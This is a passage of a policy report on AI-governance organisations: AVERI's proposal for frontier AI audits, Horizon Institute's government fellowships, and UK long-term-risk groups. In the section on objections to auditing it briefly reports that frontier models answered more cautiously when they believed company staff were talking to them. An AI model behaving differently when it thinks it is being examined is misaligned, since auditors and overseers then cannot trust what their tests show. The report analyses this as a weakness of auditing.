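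AVERI takes no cash from frontier developers but accepts free use of their models, according to TBPN Digest's *Miles Brundage launches AVERI, an independent AI auditing institute* (2026). Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab had offered this by the launch.

AVERI does not sell audits, so a law requiring them would not bring it fees. It plans a few pilot audits to develop methods, and expects accounting firms, cybersecurity testers and start-ups to do the regular audits.

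### What auditors would examine

AVERI published its proposal on the day it launched. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that auditors check whether a company's statements about safety and security are true, and judge its systems and practices against relevant standards. Both jobs require information that the public can't see.

Audits would cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems (including loss of control), theft or sabotage, and harm from people's relationships with AI, such as emotional dependence. They would not cover broad economic change.

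The proposal is to audit the whole company, because a sound finding about one model can mislead. A company may have a well-protected public chatbot and a riskier model that only its staff use. It may also change a filter or give a model a new tool after the audit. Auditors would therefore examine three things together: the models and the software around them, the computing hardware and what it is running, and how the company makes decisions.

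Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance, which indicate how much an outsider can rely on an audit's result. They stress that the costs are very uncertain, and the dates for the top two levels assume large investments soon.

| Level | Length | Typical access | What it could detect | Cost | Feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Tests through the model's programming interface; company statements | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal | $300,000–$600,000 | Now |
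| 2, moderate | Months | Internal documents, samples of logs, staff interviews | Sloppy practice; selective reporting of test results | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| 3, high | Several years | All models, training data and relevant decisions | Most concealment; large secret training runs | Several million dollars a year | Perhaps early 2027 |
| 4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, surprise inspections | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Several million dollars a year | Perhaps late 2027 |

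They recommend level 1 for all frontier AI and level 2, as a near-term goal, for the leading companies.

Suppose a company says its new model can't reliably help with a novel cyberattack. A level 1 auditor runs hacking tests for three weeks and finds no evidence that it can. The auditor still has to trust that customers get the same model and that the company reported its own tests fairly.

A level 2 auditor repeats some of the company's tests and reads the logs, where they might find that the company ran one test five times and published only the lowest score. The auditor also compares statistical patterns in the outputs to confirm that customers are using the model under audit, and checks whether managers followed the release procedure.

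Neither auditor would find a second model that the company had hidden. At level 3, the auditor also checks how the company used its computing power. If its chips ran for 9 million chip-days in a quarter and its records account for only 8 million, the company has to explain how it used the other million.

### Access and secrecy

Companies have good reasons to limit access, because a leaked model or training method could be very valuable to a competitor or a foreign government. Brundage and colleagues borrow solutions from other industries. Auditors could work on company premises, use laptops the company controls and sign confidentiality agreements. Companies could also show the most sensitive material to only part of the audit team, as they do in mergers.

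The company would be unable to watch the auditors' tests or train its models on them. If it refused access without a good reason, the auditors would draw an unfavourable conclusion. The company's board would get the full report, and the public would get a summary that the auditors had confirmed was fair.

Payment is harder to solve, because an auditor has a reason to please the company that chooses and pays it, even if the fee doesn't depend on the result. Accounting rules treat a client that supplies 10% or 15% of a firm's fees as a possible threat to independence, but there may be too few frontier developers for a specialist AI auditor to keep each client's share below that. At level 3 and above, Brundage and colleagues want the money to come from someone other than the company. They also want a body to inspect the auditors, modelled on the one Congress created for accountants after the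 Enron scandal.

### Who would demand audits

Business customers might want audits before they rely on a model, and insurers might require them before covering AI risks. Investors might too, particularly if AI companies sell shares to the public. But a company that sells no products has no customers to satisfy, and some companies may gain by cutting corners. Brundage and colleagues therefore also suggest that governments require audits of the AI they buy, and discuss a general legal requirement for audits.

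They are wary of rewarding audits with legal protection, which Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed in March. They think a broad liability shield in return for a shallow audit would leave almost everyone worse off.

### How expertise becomes a position

Brundage's years at OpenAI help him explain what a company could show an auditor and what it would resist showing. He also has standing at other research organisations. IFP's *Miles Brundage* lists an IFP fellowship and advisory work for Epoch AI and the RAND Corporation.

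*Frontier AI Auditing* has 48 authors, only five of them from AVERI. The others include the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio and staff of the testing groups METR and Apollo Research. A congressional aide who asks several experts about audits could easily end up consulting two or three of the authors. However, the list is weaker evidence of agreement than a joint letter, because the authors state that they don't all endorse every claim.

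AVERI also helps write standards. Its staff worked on AEF-1, the first standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, a coalition of research groups. AEF-1 covers matters such as conflicts of interest and evaluators' freedom to choose their methods. Brundage calls it a "bronze standard" and wants a more detailed one.

Such details have become more useful as states have begun to legislate. Illinois's governor signed the audit bill, SB 315, on 6 July 2026. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues call it the first state law to require independent audits of frontier developers (*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). It applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). At that threshold, a $1 million audit would cost 0.2% of annual revenue.

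The annual audits start on 1 January 2028 and must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. No such standards exist yet for frontier AI. Whoever writes the standards that auditors adopt will decide much of what the law means in practice, and AVERI is well placed to help write them.

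### Bills and company practice in 2026

AVERI's contribution to the year's legislation is hard to establish because the idea of compulsory audits is older than AVERI. The Center for AI Policy's model bill included them in 2024, and New York's legislature passed an audit clause that negotiators later removed, according to NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). Other groups have clearer claims to credit. The Transparency Coalition, for example, says in *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* that its team offered wording in Illinois and testified in California.

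California passed two laws in 2026, one to develop standards for auditors and one to register them. Virginia told a legislative commission to study how to license them. All three measures deal with the quality of auditors, a central concern of AVERI's proposal, but the overlap doesn't show where legislators got the idea.

AVERI's known contacts with Congress are more modest. Brundage spoke on a panel attended by staff of several House committees, including Judiciary and Financial Services, according to Fathom's *Congressional Briefing*. Fathom donates to AVERI, and Fathom's president, who moderated the panel, advises AVERI. Brundage has also made his case publicly in *Scaling Laws*, where he and Rozenshtein discussed the weaknesses of the Californian and New York laws and the reasons for auditing companies instead of individual models (Rozenshtein and Brundage, 2026).

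Some people already think of AVERI as an auditor, though it does not want to be one. In *Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America’s Strongest AI Safety Bill*, Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project suggested that developers could use the large accounting firms or members of the AI Evaluator Forum, including AVERI, as auditors.

Companies moved quickly in the autumn, after the summer's AI incidents. On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies and giving them the right to publish their findings. The same month, 20 signatories asked the Senate for mandatory evaluations. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed with the White House in December to hire external auditors by the end of the year. The promises are voluntary,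 and the published deadlines don't specify a level of assurance or when the auditors must finish.

### Who brings evidence to regulators

Federal agencies often ask for written comments before they make a rule, which gives expert groups another way to reach officials. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, November 2026) examined the evidence in comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. Of the 13,698 comments collected, 2,664 remained after the removal of those under two pages, mass-campaign letters and unusable files. Ordinary citizens wrote most of the short comments, so the study reveals little about them.

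The researchers used a language model to extract each comment's citations. On 101 documents they had marked by hand, it found 81% to 90% of the citations, depending on the type. They then compared commenters, allowing for comment length and repeated comments by the same organisation.

A business comment of typical length cited about four sources, while one from a university or civil society group cited more than nine. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses did, and trade associations cited legal sources more than three times as often as individual firms did. Firms may be describing their own experience and leaving their associations to cite the law.

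In one part of the analysis, over half of the commenters cited their own organisation's work. Just 38 commenters, including 13 civil society groups and 10 businesses, made 55% of these self-citations.

Because civil society groups cite many kinds of evidence, Tran and colleagues call them "honest brokers", meaning that they widen the choice of policies. This label is generous, since a group can cite laws, articles and government reports that all support one proposal, and the study did not record which policies the comments favoured. By the same definition, AVERI is an "issue advocate" because it argues for one policy, however many sources it cites.

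The study did not measure influence either, but it suggests that a new non-profit will not stand out by citing a lot of research, since similar groups already do. Knowledge of how AI companies actually test and release their models is scarcer.

### Objections and replies

AVERI's knowledge comes partly from people who have worked for the companies it wants to hold to account. Some may keep friends, habits of thought or shares from those jobs, and AVERI's free use of models is a benefit even if it isn't cash. But insiders can also be useful critics. Brundage told Kahn that AVERI's donors from AI companies "know where the bodies are buried" and want more accountability. AVERI also limits the conflict of interest by refusing cash from frontier developers. It could go further by publishing the value of its free model use and any shares its staff hold in AI companies.

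Critics could also point to the policy itself. Brundage thinks government approval before a model's release will "rarely if ever be the right approach". This view is more convenient for companies than that of the Center for AI Policy, which wanted an office that could block releases. But his proposal also includes surprise inspections and auditors whom the company does not pay, which few companies would choose.

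Auditors may also grow too close to the companies they audit. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko quotes the law professor Lilian Edwards, who called Amodei's plan to embed evaluators "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Using several audit teams with limited terms, and banning auditors from going straight to work for a client, would reduce that danger but not remove it.

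Audits could also reassure people without making AI much safer. Enron's auditor, for example, approved its accounts. In Illinois, audits will mainly test whether a developer follows its own safety plan, so a company with a weak plan could pass. Models may also behave differently when examined. According to Krywko, Transluce researchers found that frontier models answered somewhat more cautiously when they believed they were talking to AI company staff.

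Even a useful audit can have a mixed effect, because Brundage and colleagues expect audits to encourage wider use of AI. Suppose an audit finds half of a model's serious faults and the company fixes 60% of those, leaving 70% of the serious faults in place. If harm rises in proportion to use, a 43% increase in use would cancel the benefit. The audit would still help if the new users had switched from a more dangerous model.

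AVERI's main reply is that reports should state their level of assurance and expire when a system changes. That would discourage people from treating a three-week test as a guarantee, but getting a company to act on bad findings would still take a law, an insurer or a customer willing to leave.

The trade association NetChoice (2026) opposed the Illinois bill because there were no recognised standards, certified auditors or established methods. AVERI largely agrees that these are missing but wants to fill the gap. The law allows almost 18 months between signature and the first audits, which is a tight schedule. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an audit team needs an expert for every role on the development team.

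Events could also make a group's single policy less relevant. The FRONTIER Act could displace Illinois's audit rule before it takes effect, and a ban on superintelligence would make other questions more urgent. But governments would still need a way to verify a ban or a slowdown, and level 4 is meant to be strong enough for a treaty.

Success may be the more immediate problem, because now that six large companies have promised to hire auditors, a general call for audits no longer distinguishes AVERI. In November, Desai (2026), whose firm sells such assessments, was already asking in *Schellman CEO* who would audit the auditors. AVERI has had an answer since January, though no federal body yet has the power to audit the auditors.

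## Horizon Institute for Public Service: placing experts in government offices

The Horizon Institute for Public Service is a Washington non-profit that finds specialists in AI, biotechnology and other new technologies and pays them to work as fellows in government offices and think tanks, usually for a year or two. Horizon supplies staff and takes no policy positions, whereas AVERI and the lobbying groups advise officials from outside and ask for particular policies.

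Remco Zwetsloot, a political scientist, co-founded Horizon in 2022. The idea came to him while he was hiring for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University. In The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023), he recalled applicants who knew the technology well but had never worked in policy. Hiring policy people and teaching them the basics of AI was less risky, and he knew of few programmes where the technical applicants could get policy experience. Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, let him run a fellowship as a trial and provided almost $3 million for the 2022 fellows.

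### From application to placement

Candidates for the 2027 fellowship had to apply by 30 August 2026. According to Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026), they answer written questions, take a short paid work test and attend interviews, and Horizon checks their references. They need to know a technology well, whether through a job, research or private study, but don't need policy experience.

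Training runs from January to March, part-time and online, so that fellows can keep their jobs. They learn how the federal government works, practise writing memos, and spend a weekend in Washington meeting people who work on technology policy. In April and May they approach possible hosts. Horizon makes introductions and helps them prepare for interviews, but fellows and hosts decide for themselves whether to work together. Most fellows get several offers. They usually start that summer. Horizon pays their salaries, and the host directs all their work.

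In July 2026 Horizon also advertised a faster programme, the AI Rapid Response Fellowship, for experienced people who could start work on AI security in the executive branch as soon as possible. The table compares its terms, as given in *Horizon Institute for Public Service AI Rapid Response Fellowship 2026 (Funded)* (Ogar, 2026), with those of the regular fellowship.

| Type of fellow | Typical experience | Base pay | Possible hosts |
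|---|---|---|---|
| Junior | Under 3 years, no PhD | $78,000 | Think tanks |
| Standard | 3 years or more, or a PhD | $130,000 | Congress, agencies, think tanks |
| Senior | 12 years or more | $190,000 or more | Congress, agencies, think tanks |
| Rapid Response | 2 to 6 years or more | $170,000 to $200,000 or more | Executive branch |
| Rapid Response, senior | 10 to 15 years or more | $250,000 or more | Executive branch |

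A standard fellow costs Horizon at least $150,000 a year, including $17,000 for benefits and $3,000 for professional development. The standard salary was $105,000 in 2023, when Zwetsloot said that Horizon should not pay so much that it attracted people who would later refuse a government salary. The Rapid Response pay departs from that principle, since the ordinary federal pay scale stops a little below $200,000. But unlike the regular programme, which is meant to start careers, Rapid Response is meant to fill urgent gaps.

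### What the host gets

A full-time fellow is a very large legislative subsidy. The fellow provides about 2,000 hours of work a year, while Green-Lowe thought a typical assistant has half an hour or less for AI. Fellows also attend internal meetings and see early drafts, which lobbyists rarely do.

In Hall and Deardorff's theory, however, the lobbyist decides which issue to help with, whereas Horizon leaves that choice to the host office, which could assign an AI specialist to rural broadband. One of the first fellows helped run the health department's programme of free COVID tests and masks. Others studied biotechnology research in Russia or ways to audit AI tools for fairness. Horizon gets people much closer to decisions than a lobbying group can, but it has no control over what they do there.

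### The rules on outside pay

House rules forbid members to supplement their official budgets with private money. In 1977 a House ethics committee extended the ban to donated services, because free labour is worth money to an office. It made an exception for internships, fellowships and similar programmes that mainly educate the participant and do not give special interests an undue advantage. The House Ethics Committee's *House Ethics Manual* (2022) adds several conditions:

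- An organisation with no ties to the congressional office should run the programme, and should be willing to confirm in writing that it sponsors the fellow.
- Members may choose their fellows but may not raise money for a programme that places fellows in their own offices.
- Fellows must follow the House's code of conduct and may not use House business cards.
- The office should not give fellows work that benefits their sponsor, or anyone else they are affiliated with, except by broadening their own knowledge.

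The House ethics committee gives the example of a scientist whose employer, a pharmaceutical company, pays her to spend a year with the House Science Committee. She may do so if she does not work on legislation that would directly benefit the company. The ethics committee says the House technically cannot enforce its rules against people it does not employ, so compliance depends largely on the member who takes the fellow.

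The exception covers only programmes that benefit the participant more than the office. Horizon fits it fairly well, because it trains its fellows and helps them start new careers, but it also presents the fellowship as a way to give government the expertise it lacks.

Senators may accept fellows on similar terms. Under the *United States Senate Manual, 116th Congress*, a person paid by an outside source agrees in writing to follow the Senate's code of conduct and then counts as an employee for that purpose. The office must file the agreement for any fellow who will work full-time for more than 90 days, according to a guide from the Senate Ethics Committee (2021). The fellow's supervisor must also report who pays the fellow and how much. The House has no such requirement, according to POGO's *Insidious and Totally Legal Way That Industry Has Infiltrated Congress*.

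The relevant law for federal agencies is the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970, which allows them to exchange staff temporarily with states, universities and other eligible organisations (eCFR, 2006). The Act does not seem to cover fellowships in Congress, although journalists have cited it as the basis for them. Its definition of a federal agency, available from GovInfo, includes the Library of Congress and the Congressional Budget Office but no member's or committee's office. Federal personnel officials may add similar legislative agencies, but the House and Senate have their own rules for accepting fellows.

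### Why Horizon takes no positions

These rules give Horizon a strong reason to stay out of policy disputes. If it campaigned for tighter controls on chip exports, a House office could no longer safely let a Horizon fellow work on that issue, which is where a specialist would be most useful. Neutrality also lets Horizon place people with both parties and protects fellows who later want to work for either.

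Horizon cannot ask its fellows to support a bill, and claiming credit for one would damage its access. Donors therefore have to judge it mainly by how many people it places and what those people do next.

### Older fellowships

This arrangement predates Horizon. The American Association for the Advancement of Science has sent scientists to work in Congress since 1973, and smaller societies run their own versions. Harsh Desai, the American Nuclear Society's congressional fellow in 2014, worked for Senator Dianne Feinstein. He is now an executive at the nuclear company Zeno Power and chairs the society's fellowship committee, according to the society's *Former Congressional Fellows talk about the Hill*. TechCongress, a non-partisan programme that places technologists in congressional offices, had run its fellowship for a decade when it published *Announcing Our 2025 Fellows*.

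Horizon also places people in agencies and think tanks, and it concentrates on a few technologies. Other fellows also have sponsors with an interest in policy. A nuclear society has an interest in nuclear policy, and companies pay some fellows in Congress. Horizon attracted more suspicion partly because so much of its early money came from one donor with well-known views on AI.

### Placements and later careers

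By January 2026 Horizon had placed more than 80 fellows in full-time posts and was preparing another 35, its largest group yet, according to the Horizon Institute for Public Service's job notice *Senior Program Associate (Accelerator & Fellowship)* (2026). Its groups had more than doubled in size since the start, and a shortage of its own staff was the main limit on further growth.

Horizon also runs a part-time online programme, the Career Accelerator, for people who want to move into AI policy. The first two groups had more than 60 participants and received about $400,000 in career grants. Horizon planned to take 100 to 150 or more people a year and to raise the grants to over $1 million annually.

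Almost every fellow finds a host, which shows demand, though an office has little reason to turn down a trained specialist whose salary someone else pays. A better sign is that hosts and other employers hire fellows after Horizon stops paying them. By Horizon's count in July 2026, more than 90% of former fellows had moved into full-time jobs in policy and government. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* gave the figure as 100% when the programme was smaller.

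TechCongress fellows have followed a similar path. *From Fellows to Staffers* (TechCongress, 2025) lists one who became an adviser to Senator Cynthia Lummis on AI and export controls and another who joined the staff of the House Foreign Affairs Committee.

The 90% figure doesn't show how many of these people would have found policy jobs anyway. Horizon deliberately chooses applicants who want such careers. Suppose 60% of the finalists it narrowly rejects also get into policy. Then the fellowship would have added about 30 policy careers for every 100 fellows, and at $150,000 per fellow, each extra career would have cost $500,000. Horizon could replace the assumed 60% with real data by following up its rejected finalists.

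Neither number measures influence. A fellow may write the first draft of an important bill or spend the year answering letters, and counts as one placement either way.

### The Politico investigation

In an October 2023 investigation into Open Philanthropy's influence on AI policy, Politico reported that the organisation was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, agencies and think tanks. Lazzaro (2023) summarised the investigation for Fortune in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*.

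Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, was leading Congress's work on AI regulation. The three senators who helped him most, Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, each had a fellow who worked on AI or a closely related subject. So did Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had recently proposed a licensing system for AI. His fellow had come straight from OpenAI, to which Open Philanthropy had committed $30 million in 2017. Other fellows worked at the Defense, State and Homeland Security departments and for two committees that were helping to write AI rules.

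Critics cited by Politico feared that the fellows would draw Congress towards long-term dangers and away from rules that would restrain companies immediately. Many also saw a conflict of interest in a donor paying people who worked on policies it cared about. The AI researcher Deborah Raji argued that licensing would entrench a few large companies that are part of Open Philanthropy's network, according to The New American's *Big Money AI Tech Network Has Tentacles Throughout Washington*.

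Open Philanthropy's funding extended beyond the fellowship. A few days later Matsakis (2023), in *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington*, put its total spending on preventing harm from future AI at more than $330 million. It had funded the Center for AI Safety, which had just registered its first lobbyist, and the Center for a New American Security, an established think tank. It had also given $2.7 million to Rethink Priorities, which was funding the new Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. A Senate office could therefore have mistaken a fellow, a think tank's report and a lobbyist for three independent sources when the same donor had funded all of them. The article also mentioned ARI, but its co-founder Eric Gastfriend was then funding it himself.

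Open Philanthropy's spokesman, Mike Levine, denied that it had any say in choosing, training or placing Horizon's fellows. He said Horizon's founders had run the fellowship as Open Philanthropy consultants until they could set up their own organisation. Zwetsloot also described the relationship as hands-off. He told the Chronicle that Horizon does not teach fellows what policies to support and refuses money from donors who want to influence specific policy outcomes. Discussing fellows who came from AI companies, he said he had found some former employees of such companies quite critical of the industry.

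Open Philanthropy had publicly advertised the original fellowship, with placements due to begin in 2022, so Lazzaro exaggerated in calling the influence covert. But the advertisement also weakens the funder's defence. It listed the long-term effects of technologies such as AI and biotechnology as one of Open Philanthropy's top priorities, so the funder had set the programme's purpose even if Zwetsloot chose the first fellows without interference.

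The conflict of interest is hard to judge because the House rule forbids work that benefits a fellow's sponsor but does not mention the sponsor's donors, in this case Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. They would not obviously make money from an AI safety law, though they might get a policy they wanted. Congress never passed an AI licensing law, so any fellows who pushed for one did not succeed.

### Donors and recruitment since 2023

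Horizon's first donor continued to fund it. Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna, gave it $11.8 million in 2023, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. This was about four times the original grant. Horizon also had other supporters by then, including the Lonsdale Family Philanthropic Fund and the Maurice Amado Foundation.

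Horizon's funding became harder to trace in 2024. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, which draws on tax filings, lists $7.5 million from the National Philanthropic Trust and $3.4 million from Vanguard Charitable. Both manage donor-advised funds, in which a donor gives money to a charity and later recommends where it should go. The public filing names the charity but usually not the donor, so outsiders cannot tell whether the money came from new supporters or from earlier ones by a different route. Horizon has been more open about its fellows, and the Examiner took some of its evidence from profiles Horizon had published.

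Horizon still recruits among effective altruists, whose online opportunities board advertised the *2026 Horizon Fellowship*. But university careers services advertise its programmes too, and in August 2026 it ran a three-day workshop with the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-of-centre think tank, according to Harvard University's *2026 AI Innovation & Security Policy Workshop* (2026). Participants were to meet people working on AI policy in the administration and Congress.

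### Whether selection alone can steer policy

Horizon told the Examiner that its fellows "span the ideological spectrum", and it does not screen applicants for their opinions. That does not guarantee a balanced group. Suppose that 20% of AI specialists interested in policy consider extinction the most important risk, but 50% of Horizon's applicants do because of where they heard about Horizon. A panel that ignored opinions would still choose a group in which about half held that view. Nobody would need to give these fellows instructions, because they would decide which experts to call and which risks to put at the top of a memo.

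Hosts provide some protection against this, because they choose their own fellows and a legislator can ignore a memo. By the Examiner's count, nine fellows had worked for Republican offices in Congress and six for Democratic ones. Someone close to Horizon told the newspaper that fellows held a wide range of views on effective altruism and export controls. Some had published essays against apocalyptic arguments about AI or against heavy regulation.

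The Examiner's best evidence of influence concerns export controls on advanced chips, which many effective altruists support. Horizon's profile of a fellow at the House Foreign Affairs Committee mentioned her work "supporting export controls". Another fellow studied export controls at the Bureau of Industry and Security. Both received offers to stay in government. Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, had a Horizon fellow too. In August 2025 he introduced the GAIN AI Act, which would let American customers buy the best chips before foreign ones. His office did not respond when the Examiner asked if the fellow had helped with the bill.

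None of this shows that a fellow changed anyone's mind. Many Republicans who worry about China want export controls for their own reasons, and an office that wants them might look for a fellow who agrees. Hall and Deardorff would expect the fellow to help such an office do more of what it already wanted. That would still affect policy, and the effect could be large if nobody else in the office understood chips.

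Horizon also has a small influence on policy through the subjects it funds. It pays for specialists in AI and biotechnology rather than housing or pensions, so the offices that host them can do more work on AI than they otherwise could, whatever the fellows believe. An anonymous survey of fellows and rejected applicants would show whether the selection also favours particular opinions about AI.

### After the change of administration

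Horizon fared well after President Trump returned to office in 2025. Unlike the Center for AI Policy, it had no model bill to rewrite, and it already had fellows working with Republicans. The Heritage Foundation, which later joined ABF, had recruited Horizon fellows. Former fellows have since taken jobs at the Department of War, the administration's name for the Defense Department. The 35 fellows of 2026 and the Rapid Response programme suggest that demand from government has continued to grow, although Horizon's growth also depends on how much donors will fund.

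The administration also wants its own technical staff. In December 2025 it announced the US Tech Force, which aimed to recruit about 1,000 technologists for one- or two-year terms starting in spring 2026 (Euronews, 2025). Zwetsloot had argued in 2023 that fellowships were not a long-term solution and that government needed permanent experts. If agencies can hire enough specialists themselves, they will need Horizon less. But the Tech Force also lets technology companies send experienced employees on leave to train and mentor its recruits, so outside influence may be a concern there too.

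## Centre for Long-Term Resilience and Simon Institute: advice on long-term risks

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR) in London and the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance in Geneva advise officials on dangers that may take decades to arrive or do harm for centuries. CLTR works mainly with British government departments, and the Simon Institute works with diplomats at the United Nations. Their field, long-term governance, is unusually difficult because the people it is mainly meant to protect do not exist yet, so they can't vote, lobby or hire lobbyists.

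### Why future people have no lobby

*Representation of Future Generations in United Kingdom Policy-Making* (Jones, O'Brien and Ryan, 2024), a chapter first published as an article in 2018, explains why governments neglect global catastrophes. A country that spends money to prevent one bears the whole cost, but everyone in the world benefits. Many of the beneficiaries are not yet born, and politicians who face an election in a few years get little reward for helping them.

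Giving future people representatives is the obvious remedy, though it is unclear even how many they should have, as Zwarthoed (2018) points out in *Political Representation of Future Generations*. If future people outnumber the living by 100 to one, representation by population would leave the living with about 1% of the seats. Jones and colleagues mention a further, philosophical puzzle but set it aside. Today's policies affect who will be born, so a person born in 2150 may owe their existence to the policy that harmed them.

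In niche theory terms, a group that works for future people can't get members or money from them. It needs donors and legislators who are willing to act on other people's behalf.

Several countries have nevertheless created official bodies for the purpose. This table draws on the six that Jones and colleagues compared.

| Body | Years | Main powers |
|---|---|---|
| Finland's Committee for the Future | Since 1993 | Advises parliament and responds to government reports on the future |
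| Israel's Commission for Future Generations | 2001–2006 | Could propose bills and in effect veto them |
| Scotland's Futures Forum | Since 2005 | Holds events and publishes studies |
| Hungary's Commissioner for Future Generations | 2008–2012 | Could investigate complaints, go to court and call for an end to environmental damage |
| Singapore's Centre for Strategic Futures | Since 2009 | Advises and trains civil servants |
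| Wales's Future Generations Commissioner | Since 2016 | Makes recommendations that public bodies must follow |

Jones and colleagues conclude that politicians tend to get rid of a body that has too much power too early. Members of Israel's parliament complained that the commission interfered in their work, and they did not appoint a successor when the first commissioner's term ended. Hungary's commissioner handled more than 200 substantial cases a year until a new government merged the post with three others and cut its powers and budget. Finland's committee has no formal power over legislation and has lasted longest.

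There are only six cases, and both closures had other causes besides the bodies' power. Israel's parliament also cited the cost, and Hungary's government was rewriting the whole constitution. Wales has kept a commissioner with fairly strong powers. Still, given this pattern, reformers face an awkward choice, because a body weak enough to survive may be too weak to protect anyone. Jones and colleagues chose feasibility, partly because Britain has no entrenched constitution and a later Parliament can repeal any law that sets up such a body. They thought support from several parties would protect it better than legal powers, and their first recommendation was for an all-party parliamentary group.

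### The parliamentary group for future generations

An all-party parliamentary group, or APPG, is an informal group of British MPs and peers who share an interest. It needs about ten members, must register with Parliament and must elect its officers every year. It has no formal powers. It also receives no public funding, so a charity or company often pays for a secretariat, which organises meetings, recruits members and helps them with speeches.

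Cambridge students who had worked on existential risk research created the APPG for Future Generations in October 2017. It launched in Parliament the following January, with the Labour MP Daniel Zeichner as chair and 17 other members, according to CSER, the university's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. The centre supported the group and was open about its purpose, writing that the APPG would lead to better discussion of future generations "and hence existential risk" (CSER). *New APPG launched to fight for Future Generations*, written by a guest at the launch, also notes the founders' background in existential risk (Hanton, 2018).

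Students and volunteers ran the secretariat until March 2019. Sam Hilton, a former civil servant, and Caroline Baylon, who had worked on defence and foresight, then took over with about £30,000. Membership grew from 23 at that time to 108 in June 2021, including 38 Labour members, 29 Conservatives and 19 crossbench peers, who belong to no party. The money came from funds close to effective altruism. By June 2022 the Survival and Flourishing Fund had given over $250,000 and Effective Altruism Funds over $60,000, according to the EA Forum's *All-Party Parliamentary Group for Future Generations*.

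The secretariat's work was a typical legislative subsidy. Staff drafted part of a speech for the Liberal Democrat MP Wera Hobhouse, wrote newspaper articles for members to sign and helped redraft a Wellbeing of Future Generations Bill for Lord Bird, the group's co-chair. The bill, which never became law, would have created a national commissioner and required an assessment of how each policy change would affect future generations. The secretariat described the APPG as "not a lobby group", although staff spent about 35% of their time on campaigns.

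### What the group's successes were worth

The secretariat reported its results in more detail than most advocacy groups do. Brian and Hilton (2021), in *APPG for Future Generations Impact report*, put the cost of 13 months' work by the equivalent of 1.7 full-time staff at £63,500. They counted two important policy successes in that period and claimed a rate of about one for every £35,000 spent.

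One was in Scotland, where the group helped the MP Philippa Whitford draft a resolution for the Scottish National Party's conference. The party then promised a law that would make public bodies consider the long-term effects of their decisions. Brian and Hilton gave the APPG 95% of the credit and estimated a 95% chance that the party would not have made the promise otherwise.

The other was the British government's promise, in its March 2021 review of security and foreign policy, to reconsider how it assessed national risks. Hilton had recommended this in a paper, and a deputy national security adviser wrote to thank him for contributing to the review. Here the figures were 85% for credit and 67% for the chance that the government would not have made the promise without the group. Brian and Hilton admitted that officials may already have been planning it, because the promise had come so easily.

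Multiplying each pair of percentages gives about 1.5 successes, at £43,000 each. But both of the successes counted were promises. In a December 2025 retrospective, Sam Hilton judged that Scotland was unlikely to appoint a commissioner and that the government's handling of extreme risks had improved only gradually. Without the Scottish promise, the cost per success rises to about £111,000, which is still cheap for a change in national policy if the group's estimate of its own share is right. Few advocacy groups revisit their claims after five years, and Hilton recommends that more do.

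Hilton cut his work for the group to a day a week or less in 2021 after he failed to raise enough money, and its only full-time employee resigned in March 2022. Baylon later ran the secretariat alone. When a family emergency took her abroad in early 2024, the group had no money to pay a substitute, and it lost its registration that March. According to Hilton, it re-registered and began holding events again in November 2025. The group had still not published its large inquiry into long-term policymaking, which had taken evidence from former ministers and heads of the civil service.

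The group had more than 100 members, but they could not keep it going because none of them was responsible for its daily work. Hilton was relieved to find that other organisations had kept pressing for better risk management in the meantime. CLTR, which had helped with his paper, was one of them.

### Extreme risks as a matter of insurance

CLTR's early leaders had worked in government. Angus Mercer, its chief executive, had been a policy adviser and head of external affairs at the Department for International Development (CSER). Sophie Dannreuther, its director, had worked in seven departments (CSER).

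CLTR describes its subject as "extreme risks", meaning threats with high impact and global reach, and calls resilience to them an insurance policy. Officials can accept the case for insurance without settling philosophical questions about what we owe to future people.

Suppose, for example, that Britain faces a possible pandemic that would kill 1% of its population, or about 690,000 people, and that better preparation would reduce the chance of it by one in 10,000 each year. This would save 69 lives a year on average. If ministers value a life saved at £2 million, the preparation is worth £138 million a year, even without counting any benefit to future generations.

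The argument is weaker for measures whose benefits come mostly after everyone alive today has died. Someone who wants the government to build a refuge from which survivors could restart civilisation, for example, would have to explain why distant generations matter. By talking about resilience, CLTR gives up some of its field's more unusual proposals but gets an easier hearing for the rest.

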